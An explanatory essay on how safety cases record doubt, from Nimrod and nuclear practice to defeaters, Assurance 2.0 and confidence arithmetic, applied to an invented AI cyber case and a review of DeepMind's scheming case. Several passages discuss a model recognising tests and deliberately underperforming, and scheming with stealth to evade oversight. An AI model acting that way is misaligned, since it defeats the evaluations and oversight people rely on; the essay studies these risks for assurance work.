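# How safety cases disclose uncertainty and the judgement behind their conclusions

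## What a safety case claims and why its doubts can go unstated

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to satisfy regulators and to guide their own staff, and AI developers have recently adopted the idea. Many definitions follow the wording of the UK Ministry of Defence, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Because the setting is part of the claim, a military aircraft may have a sound case for daytime patrols but not for air-to-air refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the UK guide for such aircraft, warns that a single claim covering every operation in every environment is unlikely to be convincing.

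British safety law before the 1970s consisted largely of detailed rules for particular industries, which legislators added as accidents exposed the need. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 was an early exception, because its licensing regime required operators to produce safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then set general goals and left companies to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show compliance. Disasters encouraged the practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into it led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. A similar duty was applied to military aircraft in September 2002. In civil aviation,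 the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part.

The change from prescriptive rules to safety cases moved the burden of proof to the company. Inspectors used to check whether a company had fitted the required valve. Under a safety case regime, the company has to argue that its plant is safe, and it chooses the argument and gathers the evidence even though it wants the plant to be judged safe.

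### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for UK nuclear inspectors, defines the parts of a case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a reactor's fuel keeps its integrity in normal operation. Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the explanation of why those facts are enough to support the claim, and under what assumptions. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a full case forms a tree that runs from the top-level claim down to the evidence.

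*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an "inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is unable to cause serious harm, whatever anyone tries to do with it. Suppose a developer wants to use this argument to justify offering Model A to anyone with a free online account. The developer must show that the model cannot give cyberattackers serious help, meaning help that enables damage they could not have done with a search engine and existing hacking tools.

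| | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (top-level claim) | Model A, as offered to the public, cannot give serious help to cyberattackers in the next twelve months | If C2 to C5 all hold, C1 follows | The material under C2 to C5 |
| C2 | The test tasks cover the ways in which a model could give serious help | Security experts listed the hard steps in real attacks, and the developer wrote tasks for each step | E2: the experts' report |
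| C3 | Model A fails nearly all the tasks | A model that cannot do these steps in a test cannot do them for an attacker | E3: test report, 2 of 40 tasks solved |
| C4 | The score reflects the best that Model A can do | Engineers gave the model better tools, repeated attempts and extra training until the score stopped rising | E4: log of these efforts |
| C5 | Better tools will not overturn the result within twelve months | The pass mark leaves a margin for a year of expected progress | E5: forecast from past trends |

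Safety engineers often draw such a tree as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold the claims, called goals. Another shape holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, circles at the bottom point to the evidence, and side boxes hold context and assumptions. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has a simpler vocabulary, with an argument node between each claim and its support to explain the step. In both notations, weak evidence looks the same as strong evidence unless the author marks the difference.

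AI developers now also publish risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risk from their models and often work as safety cases in prose. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's first report ran to 104 pages and addressed the catastrophic risks one by one. The company issued another in August 2026. Prose leaves more room for qualification than a diagram does, but readers have to reconstruct the argument tree themselves. The Military Aviation Authority warns that readers of long textual cases get lost in cross-references and cannot tell how a passage bears on the overall claim.

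The author, usually the developer or operator, writes the safety case. An outside reviewer checks it and publishes a judgement. A decision-maker, perhaps a company board or a regulator, then permits or refuses the release. Buhl and colleagues describe the same sequence, though they allow for reviewers inside the company and note that a regulator may both review and decide. A doubt can be lost at each handover. The engineer who ran the tests on Model A may know that half the tasks crashed on the first attempt, the author may mention this only in an appendix, and the board may read only the summary.

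### What the authors may be unsure about

A statement that "some uncertainty remains" is of little use to that board, because it could refer to the chance of harm, the quality of the evidence or a gap in the argument.

Likelihood is the chance of harm. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A developer could estimate that chance carefully and still have poor grounds for the estimate.

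Doubts about the evidence concern whether it is misleading. Model A solved 2 of 40 tasks, but it may have recognised the test and held back. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". The tasks may also have been broken, or easy to fail for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. Any of these problems would undermine C3 or C4 without changing the reported score.

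An argument can also be incomplete even when every item of evidence is sound. If the experts behind E2 considered only network break-ins and forgot about fraudulent emails, C1 may be false even though the test report is accurate. This is the hardest doubt to write down, because an author who could name the missing branch would normally have added it.

Failing to separate the three can hide most of the risk. Suppose the developer puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in ten million if the argument is sound, but there is a one in a hundred chance that it is unsound, in which case the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall figure is 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the number in the safety case. These inputs are invented, but whenever the stated risk is tiny, the overall risk depends mostly on how far the argument can be trusted.

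### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached an exposed hot-air duct. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerns a safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a year or two before the accident. That safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the fault.

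The document contained errors of each of the kinds above, and the Military Aviation Authority lists these errors in its manual. The document put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were suffering about one such leak a fortnight. As evidence, it relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in that part of the aircraft, and it stated that the hot duct was in use only during engine start, although crews ran it throughout the flight. It also missed the hazard that a valve just forward of the duct could expel fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and that the fuel could run back along the fuselage and in through the joints.

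The safety case did record some of the doubt, however. Haddon-Cave's summary reports that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the fire hazard from the duct, number H73, carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company then gave the Ministry's project team and its adviser QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for signature. Anyone who had asked for the list of open hazards would have found H73 on it. So a safety case can meet a formal requirement to record uncertainty while the people who sign it off remain unaware of that uncertainty.

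Haddon-Cave attributed much of the failure to a shared assumption. Because the fleet had flown for 30 years, everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a talk to nuclear engineers years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that such documents tend to become "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argue that a platform is safe and do not examine what might make it unsafe. He added that GSN carries the same danger, because the desired answer is at the top of the chart from the start. He called the method "invaluable" and wanted to keep it. He also wanted operators to help write the cases, and he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to direct attention to managing risk.

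The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes the same habit in nuclear safety cases with a "good news culture". Their authors underplay difficulties, or make an unsupported assumption early on and treat it as fact in later chapters. When they invoke expert judgement, it usually favours the claim. The regulator advises authors to identify potential weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary or main conclusions, where the decision-maker will see them.

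### Whether to argue for safety at all

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the task of showing a system is safe leads to confirmation bias. This is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence the same way. Engineers whose goal is to show that a system is safe will find evidence of safety, while engineers trying to show that it is unsafe would look in other places and interpret the same test differently. Doubts then go unstated because nobody thought of them, even though the author of the safety case isn't deliberately hiding anything.

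Leveson has also suggested that the regulator comes to share the author's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, was not persuaded. In the mailing-list exchange *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator do not suffer badly from the same bias. His question suggests that independence and professional culture matter at least as much as the format. The matter is unsettled, as Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe that they do.

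Ryan Greenblatt raises a similar worry about AI in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the effect would be worse in an AI company than elsewhere, because the company would very likely go ahead even without a good case and would want the document to make it look responsible. He proposes instead a risk report that compiles the strongest evidence for and against risk, including incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and places where the evidence cannot rule out a danger. The report need not reach a verdict on the level of risk. The risk reports developers now publish do reach verdicts, which brings back some of the pressure he wanted to remove.

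Greenblatt himself gives the main objection to requiring developers only to report evidence of risk. If they control who looks for that evidence, the public may conclude that no compelling evidence exists, and the developers would seem to have permission to continue. If they instead had to make a case for safety and failed, the public would conclude that they cannot show their model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he predicts that they would respond with bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws would not lead to strong action. He would accept a safety case inside a risk report, where others could criticise it.

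Defenders of safety cases offer a different reply, that an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. Buhl and colleagues expect that writing out the argument will help developers and third parties spot shortcomings in a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Safety cases at AISI*, expects detailed sketches to be easier than high-level arguments "to inspect for holes". The example partly supports this. A developer that published only the score of 2 out of 40 would leave readers to work out that the score means little unless the model was trying. Once the safety case states C4, a reviewer can ask to see E4. Writing the claim down helps less with dangers that nobody considered. For those, it may help to add a section headed "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission, as the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes for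 Anthropic.

The reply also assumes that someone able and willing to challenge a safety case will read it. The Nimrod safety case made an explicit false statement about the aircraft's fire suppression system. A mechanic could have refuted it by looking at the system, but hardly any of the people who maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at York, have since argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers adopted the name of the method without much of its substance. They object that most AI safety cases begin when a model is finished and infer safety from a failure to find problems in testing. They say that in aerospace, an engine is safe to deploy because of design decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. They think Greenblatt's complaint fairly describes the AI version,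 since a proper safety case should gather evidence about risk from the beginning. This answers him on what a safety case ought to be, but it doesn't address his prediction about what companies under commercial pressure will write, and the Nimrod case came out of the same tradition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan recommend.

Their criticism of a published template for a cyber inability argument is harder to dismiss. The template rests the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Doing the same for Model A would mean placing the test score directly under C1 and leaving out C2, C4 and C5, the claims a sceptical security expert would challenge first.

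## Recording doubts inside the argument

An expert who doubts that Model A is harmless can write the doubt into the safety case, next to the claim it applies to. Safety engineers call this a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning. For example, "Half the tasks crashed on the first attempt" is a defeater because a reader can see that it gives reason to doubt the test report and can work out what would resolve the doubt.

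### Kinds of defeater

The term "defeater" comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable given what someone knows now but further information could overturn it. Suppose a wall looks red, which is a good reason to believe it is red. If the painter says he used white, that is a reason to believe the wall is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If a red lamp turns out to be shining on the wall, the wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer shows that it is. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

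*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) applies the idea to assurance cases, the broader class of documents that includes safety cases. It illustrates three kinds of defeater with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion, for example by pointing out that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence or premise, for example by pointing out that Tweety is really a bat. Tweety may well still fly, but the argument no longer gives a valid reason to think so. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, for example by pointing out that Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young, so the premise is true but the conclusion remains uncertain.

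*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses only Pollock's two kinds of defeater and treats inadequate evidence as a form of undercutting. The labels matter less than the search they prompt. An engineer looks for a counterexample to each claim, a reason each piece of evidence might be wrong, and a way each inference could have true premises and a false conclusion.

### Eliminative argumentation

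Goodenough and colleagues turned this search into a method, which they later called eliminative argumentation. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough's 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, define confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when the engineer can say which doubt it removes.

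Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs showing no user errors. A conventional case could stop there, but they also ask what would make each piece of evidence worthless. The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design, or their review process may have been poor. The logs may be inaccurate. There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity, and the users or the conditions of use may have been atypical. Goodenough and colleagues treat four of these six doubts as eliminated, but leave open whether the users and the conditions were typical.

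An engineer could raise doubts indefinitely, so they stop when no further doubt seems credible and mark that point on the diagram with an argument terminator. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists argument terminators among the five components of an eliminative argument. Each terminator records a judgement that a reviewer can challenge.

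The method's main weakness is that the list of doubts may be incomplete. Refuting every listed reason for thinking a system unsafe shows that it is safe only if the list contains all the reasons. Goodenough and colleagues record this doubt in the diagram as an undercutting defeater, which states that people may have missed some relevant design errors. Refuting the listed reasons cannot remove that doubt, so the safety case author needs separate evidence about how people compiled the list and who took part.

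Two practices help somewhat. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the UK's defence laboratory, held two "defeater workshops" with defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a countercase, an argument that the top-level claim is false. That team has the easier task, because it needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Neither practice can prove that a list of defeaters is complete, but if outsiders search seriously and find nothing new, that is a better reason to trust the list than the author's own assurance.

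### Where authors write the doubts

Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 that a safety case contain two linked arguments. The safety argument explains why the system is safe, and the confidence argument explains why a reader should trust each link of the safety argument. Markers called assurance claim points show where the two connect. In Model A's case, a marker on the line between C3 and E3 would lead to an explanation of who ran the tests and whether the tasks worked. Separating the arguments keeps the main diagram short, but a board that reads only that diagram will miss the doubts recorded in the confidence argument.

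Bloomfield and Rushby have a pattern that puts the support for a claim and the doubts about it on one diagram. One branch supports the claim with some initial level of confidence, a second branch gathers the doubts, and the step above combines them into a revised level. The author must also argue that these are the only relevant doubts. In one example Bloomfield and Rushby were not sure of that, so they added an empty entry labelled "other doubts" to show that the list may be incomplete.

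Goal Structuring Notation has an extension for showing dialectic challenges to an argument. A special arrow runs from the challenge to a goal, or to the link between two goals, and a large X marks anything that the challenge refutes. The standard leaves experts to judge how much of the rest of the argument a refutation undermines. It also lets authors choose whether the final version shows the challenges. If a diagram shows none, a reader therefore can't tell whether nobody challenged the argument or the author deleted the challenges after answering them.

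Assurance 2.0, the framework that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, requires a finished case to meet a standard of "indefeasibility", which means that the case's authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The standard allows residual doubts if the authors have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it.

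*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) divides the assessment into three perspectives. The positive perspective covers whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim. The negative perspective covers the defeaters and how they were investigated. The residual perspective covers the doubts that nobody could resolve. In the paper's example of a residual doubt, a system is built to tolerate two faults and there is good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault could still occur. Whoever writes the case then has to estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and record the decision in the case.

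### From a doubt to a decision

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record and resolve doubts. A developer or reviewer attaches a red node to any part of the case, with wording as loose as "I think there's something missing here". Someone investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a precise counter-claim, or defeater, with its own argument and evidence underneath. If that argument succeeds, the defeater is "sustained", and the developers have to change the case and perhaps the system. If the developers refute the defeater, they may keep it as commentary for later readers who have the same worry.

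Until one of these things happens, the challenged claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. A trivial query has the same effect as a fatal objection. This rule is useful during development because nobody can declare the case finished while a doubt remains uninvestigated. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI cyber misuse case, adds that developers should investigate the most significant defeaters first, since new threats may appear after deployment and need a quick answer.

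Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the process with an electrician who has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A critic objects that all three may work now but fail soon. The electrician can answer this objection for the bulb, which is a long-lasting LED, but not for the switch or the wiring, so the top claim loses its support. The objection has exposed a vague claim, which further tests of the bulb would not fix. The remedy is to define "OK", including how long the light should last, and then argue that the light meets that definition.

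An author can also close a case by accepting an unrefuted defeater as a residual risk, with a written argument that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and impact. Under these rules, an accepted defeater counts as false, just like a refuted one, and the top-level claim becomes supported again. Readers therefore can't tell from that claim's status whether the author refuted every defeater or accepted some, and have to check the defeaters' labels and the written arguments to find out.

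*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a fixed format for that written record. Each card gives the rationale for including the defeater or later dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how seriously the defeater threatens the argument. The rationale matters most for dismissed defeaters, because a reviewer has no other way to check whether the dismissal was fair. The record should also name whoever accepted a doubt, so that the doubt is less likely to go unnoticed at signing, as the open hazards in the Nimrod case did.

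Engineers disagree about whether readers of a finished case should see the resolved defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar, as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can show or hide the defeaters. Some people also think reviewers should judge the finished argument without the developers' account of its weaknesses. Hiding refuted defeaters does little harm if a reviewer can ask for them, but whoever permits the release takes on the risk from the accepted ones and can't do so knowingly if they are hidden.

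### Three doubts about Model A

The cyber example is small enough to follow three defeaters to the end. The details are invented.

D1 is an undermining defeater against E3, the test report. Because of the crashes, some of the recorded failures may be software faults. The engineers repair the tasks and run all 40 again. Every task now runs to completion, and the model still solves two. They attach the new log to E3 and mark D1 as refuted.

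D2 is a rebutting defeater against C2, the claim that the tasks cover the ways in which a model could give serious help. The experts behind E2 overlooked fraudulent emails, which attackers use to trick people into giving up passwords. This is a counterexample to C2, so the developer must accept D2 and change the case. It runs a trial in which volunteers receive emails from either Model A or an existing criminal toolkit. The model's emails fool no more people than the toolkit's. The developer rewrites C2 to include this route, adds the trial as evidence, and keeps D2 on file with a note of what changed.

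D3 is an undercutting defeater against the argument for C4, which treats the score as the model's best because it had stopped rising. The log is accurate, but the score would also stop rising if Model A had recognised the tests and was holding back. The engineers read the model's written reasoning and cannot settle the question. The developer decides to accept the doubt and discloses it in the summary:

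> Open doubt D3 concerns C4. Model A may have recognised the tests and solved fewer tasks than it could. Its written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 6 of the 40 tasks. Engineers found no plan to hold back, but a model can reason without writing everything down, so this does not rule out D3. If D3 is true, we can learn little from the test score about what Model A can do for an attacker, and C1 loses its main support. The security director, Jane Smith, accepted this doubt on 3 March for twelve months, because staff monitor accounts for attempted attacks and can withdraw the model within an hour. She will reopen it if an account shows the model completing a step it failed in the tests.

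From this statement, the board can see which claim would fail and what the developer is relying on in its place. The more familiar wording, "evaluation awareness remains a limitation of current methods", is true of most AI safety cases and gives the board nothing to decide. The fuller statement also exposes a weakness in the developer's decision. The original argument was about inability and didn't mention monitoring, so the developer now needs to add a claim that the monitoring works, with evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues allow authors to accept a flaw only if they judge it "suitably insignificant", and a doubt that could remove most of the support for C1 is hard to describe that way. The board might reasonably refuse the release or restrict it to vetted customers. The draft also lacks a likelihood for D3, which should be given as a number or a graded word.

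### Counting resolved doubts

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the state of an argument by counting how many of its doubts are resolved, and call the result a Baconian probability. Four of the six doubts about the keypad are resolved, so they write 4|6, read as "four out of six". This isn't a fraction, and it indicates almost nothing about how probable the claim is. They count only the most specific doubts, at the ends of the branches, because resolving those also removes the general doubts above them.

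Model A scores 2|3. A reader would probably take that as moderately good, although the open doubt could invalidate the central evidence and one of the resolved doubts was a software fault. The score also depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. If the author had listed each of the 20 crashed tasks as its own defeater, the same work would have scored 21|22. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and authors can raise this score by adding easy ones.

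A count cannot include doubts that nobody listed. If the developer had never thought of evaluation awareness, Model A would have scored 2|2, which Goodenough and colleagues define as total confidence. An author who looks harder and finds a doubt that cannot be resolved therefore gets a worse score than a careless author who misses it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that several authors have described limitations of the measure. Its inventors themselves say that the total is "not so interesting" and that the remaining doubts deserve the attention. Someone then has to decide whether those doubts are important enough to work on, and a list of them helps with that decision more than a score does.

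### The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 that listed doubts about its own argument. The case argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the case in detail using Assurance 2.0.

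DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, to get past oversight, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use that knowledge. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

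Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. One of them, Bloomfield, had co-invented the framework they were applying. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. They then checked the scope of the top-level claim, drew a model of the system, worked out ways it could cause severe harm, and examined the evidence. Two reviewers went through the argument node by node, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three countercases. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, following Leveson's advice on countering confirmation bias.

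Several of the reviewers' concerns are about what the case covers. The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument addresses only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

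The reviewers' most important objection is to the branch about necessary abilities. A model may not need good situational awareness if its instructions, memory or tools supply the information it lacks, and it may not need great stealth if it can chain together actions that each look harmless. Showing that the model lacks one of these abilities would therefore not be enough to show that it is safe, so they recommend that DeepMind argue that it lacks both.

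The reviewers also dispute a supporting premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody at either company had to hide anything for the damage to happen. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its losses of about $460 million fall below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail but are weaker evidence of how well those controls catch someone who is trying to do damage.

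The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests repeat one pattern, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so they count about three distinct tests. They think two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support. They conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tests like these, and only weakly support the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. The model might also have underperformed deliberately, which is the same doubt as D3 and a possibility DeepMind had listed itself.

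The countercases extend these points. One is that behavioural tests cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent, and another is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying it. The last is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation, such as how it controls updates after the tests.

The review's appendix lists 20 defeaters, or doubts about the argument. The reviewers note that DeepMind had already disclosed ten of them, including the speed of AI systems, the economic pressure to weaken oversight and the small number of human test subjects. They praise the case as unusually explicit and say that its publication made their work possible.

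Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for calling its ten defeaters important and then saying that the case would nevertheless hold in the near future. They infer that DeepMind regarded the remaining risks as acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why anyone should accept them. In Assurance 2.0 terms, DeepMind had neither refuted nor properly accepted the defeaters, so the case was still open and the reviewers did not try to assess overall confidence in it. Readers cannot tell from DeepMind's list how much the defeaters matter or who decided to go ahead despite them.

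How serious this is depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind used it in deciding to deploy the model or meant it as exploratory research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. A research paper can reasonably list problems without solving them, so the complaint is much stronger if someone relied on the case to approve a release. DeepMind could have removed the ambiguity with a sentence saying which decision the document was meant to support.

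The review is also limited evidence for the structured method. The reviewers report that their first separate readings had already produced many of the final findings, at least in outline, and that people with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more. Some good early points were missing from the structured analysis, including the point that the case treats scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, although a model could have it in part. No comparison team read the same case without the framework, so it is hard to say how much the framework added beyond what six informed people would have found in four months of combined work.

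DeepMind had little part in the review. Mary Phuong, the lead author of its case, clarified the intended meaning of the top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no comments from DeepMind on the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues describe their paper as a first response and recommend several rounds of challenges and answers between reviewers and developers, which would let a developer refute a defeater, change its case or explain why it accepts the risk.

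## Stating confidence as a number

The draft statement about doubt D3 described for the board what would follow if Model A had recognised the tests, but not how likely that was. Suppose the engineers who read the model's reasoning put it at 20%. Their number is about claim C4, that the score reflects the best the model can do. The chance that an attacker will cause harm with Model A is a different number, because it also depends on whether anyone tries, how much ability the model was hiding and whether staff notice in time.

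### What a probability attached to a claim means

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim as a subjective probability, an assessor's estimate of the chance that the claim is true. Two competent assessors can give different figures for the same evidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the idea with a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, she can add that she is 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the forecast rather than the weather, so she would still need it if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 90% chance of sun. She gets the 95% from a record of past forecasts, but AI developers have no long record of similar safety cases that proved true or false.

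A developer can often raise its confidence by making a weaker claim. It might be 60% confident that Model A poses no cyber risk, but 95% confident that the chance of the model contributing to a billion-dollar attack next year is below 1%. The second claim includes a probability (1%), and the developer's confidence in that claim is another (95%), so a summary that reports only one of them is ambiguous.

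### From confidence to the chance of failure

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from what they call "the inevitability of uncertainty" and consider an expert who makes a claim about a probability. Suppose the expert claims that a system's probability of failure on each use is at most y, and has doubt x about that claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the chance of failure is at most y. With probability x it is false. The expert has said nothing about how bad the system is in that case, so the cautious assumption is that it always fails. Adding the two cases gives a conservative bound:

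chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, the doubt x is 0.01 and the claimed limit y is 0.0001. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099, or about one in 99. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the claim. If the expert claimed a failure probability ten times smaller with the same confidence, the bound would fall only to 0.01001, whereas halving the doubt in the original claim would lower it to about 0.0051. At 99% confidence, the bound cannot fall below one in 100, however small the claimed failure probability.

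The assumption that the system always fails if the argument is wrong is often far too harsh. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general formula, in which the overall risk is the risk if the argument is correct, weighted by confidence in the argument, plus the risk if it is wrong, weighted by the doubt. The invented figures near the start used this formula, with a risk of one in 1,000 if the argument was wrong. A developer who wants readers to use a milder assumption than certain failure therefore has to publish and defend a figure for the risk if the argument is wrong.

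Operating experience can also improve the worst case. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider the claim that a program has no faults at all. The chance of failure on a given use is then the chance that the program has a fault, multiplied by the chance that a faulty program fails on that use. Suppose assessors start out 90% confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs 1,000 times without failing. A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up, and one that causes very rare failures will hardly ever matter. The worst remaining possibility is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,400 uses, and even then the program has a 97% chance of getting through the next 1,000 uses, compared with a worst case of 90% before the run. This only works if future uses come at random from the same mix as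 past ones, which isn't the case when attackers look for weak points.

A conservative formula does not correct for an expert's overconfidence. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), such methods can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. If the expert above should have been 10% doubtful instead of 1%, the bound is too low by a factor of about ten.

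### How doubt accumulates

Calculating the bound requires a value for the doubt in the top-level claim, which usually rests on many smaller claims. If an inference is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises.

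With 99% confidence in each of ten premises, the doubts add up to 10%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 90%. If the premises are independent, meaning that finding one to be false does not change the probability that the others are true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The two answers are close because two premises are unlikely to be false at once. With 90% confidence in each premise, multiplication gives 35%, but the doubts add up to 100%, so the sum rule gives a lower bound of zero. However, the sum rule still holds when the premises are not independent.

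In the case for Model A, suppose the developer is 95% confident in C2, 99% in C3, 80% in C4 because of D3, and 90% in C5. The doubts are 5, 1, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 36, so confidence in C1 is at least 64%. Multiplying the four confidence levels would give 68%. Both figures assume that C1 follows from the four claims, and any doubt about that should be added to the sum.

These rules penalise thoroughness, because an author who splits an argument into more steps usually has more doubts to add. They also treat a second, independent test of the same claim as one more thing that could be false, although it should make the claim more credible.

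### Bloomfield and Rushby's method

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both rules for Assurance 2.0. They no longer recommend them for general use, because the resulting confidence in the top-level claim was always very low and hardly reflected the structure of the argument. Their December 2025 method begins only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. The assessor then works upwards from the evidence.

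One of their examples is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but that a fault might activate. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The assessor estimates how probable the claim is given each piece of evidence. Testing gives 95%. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, gives 90%.
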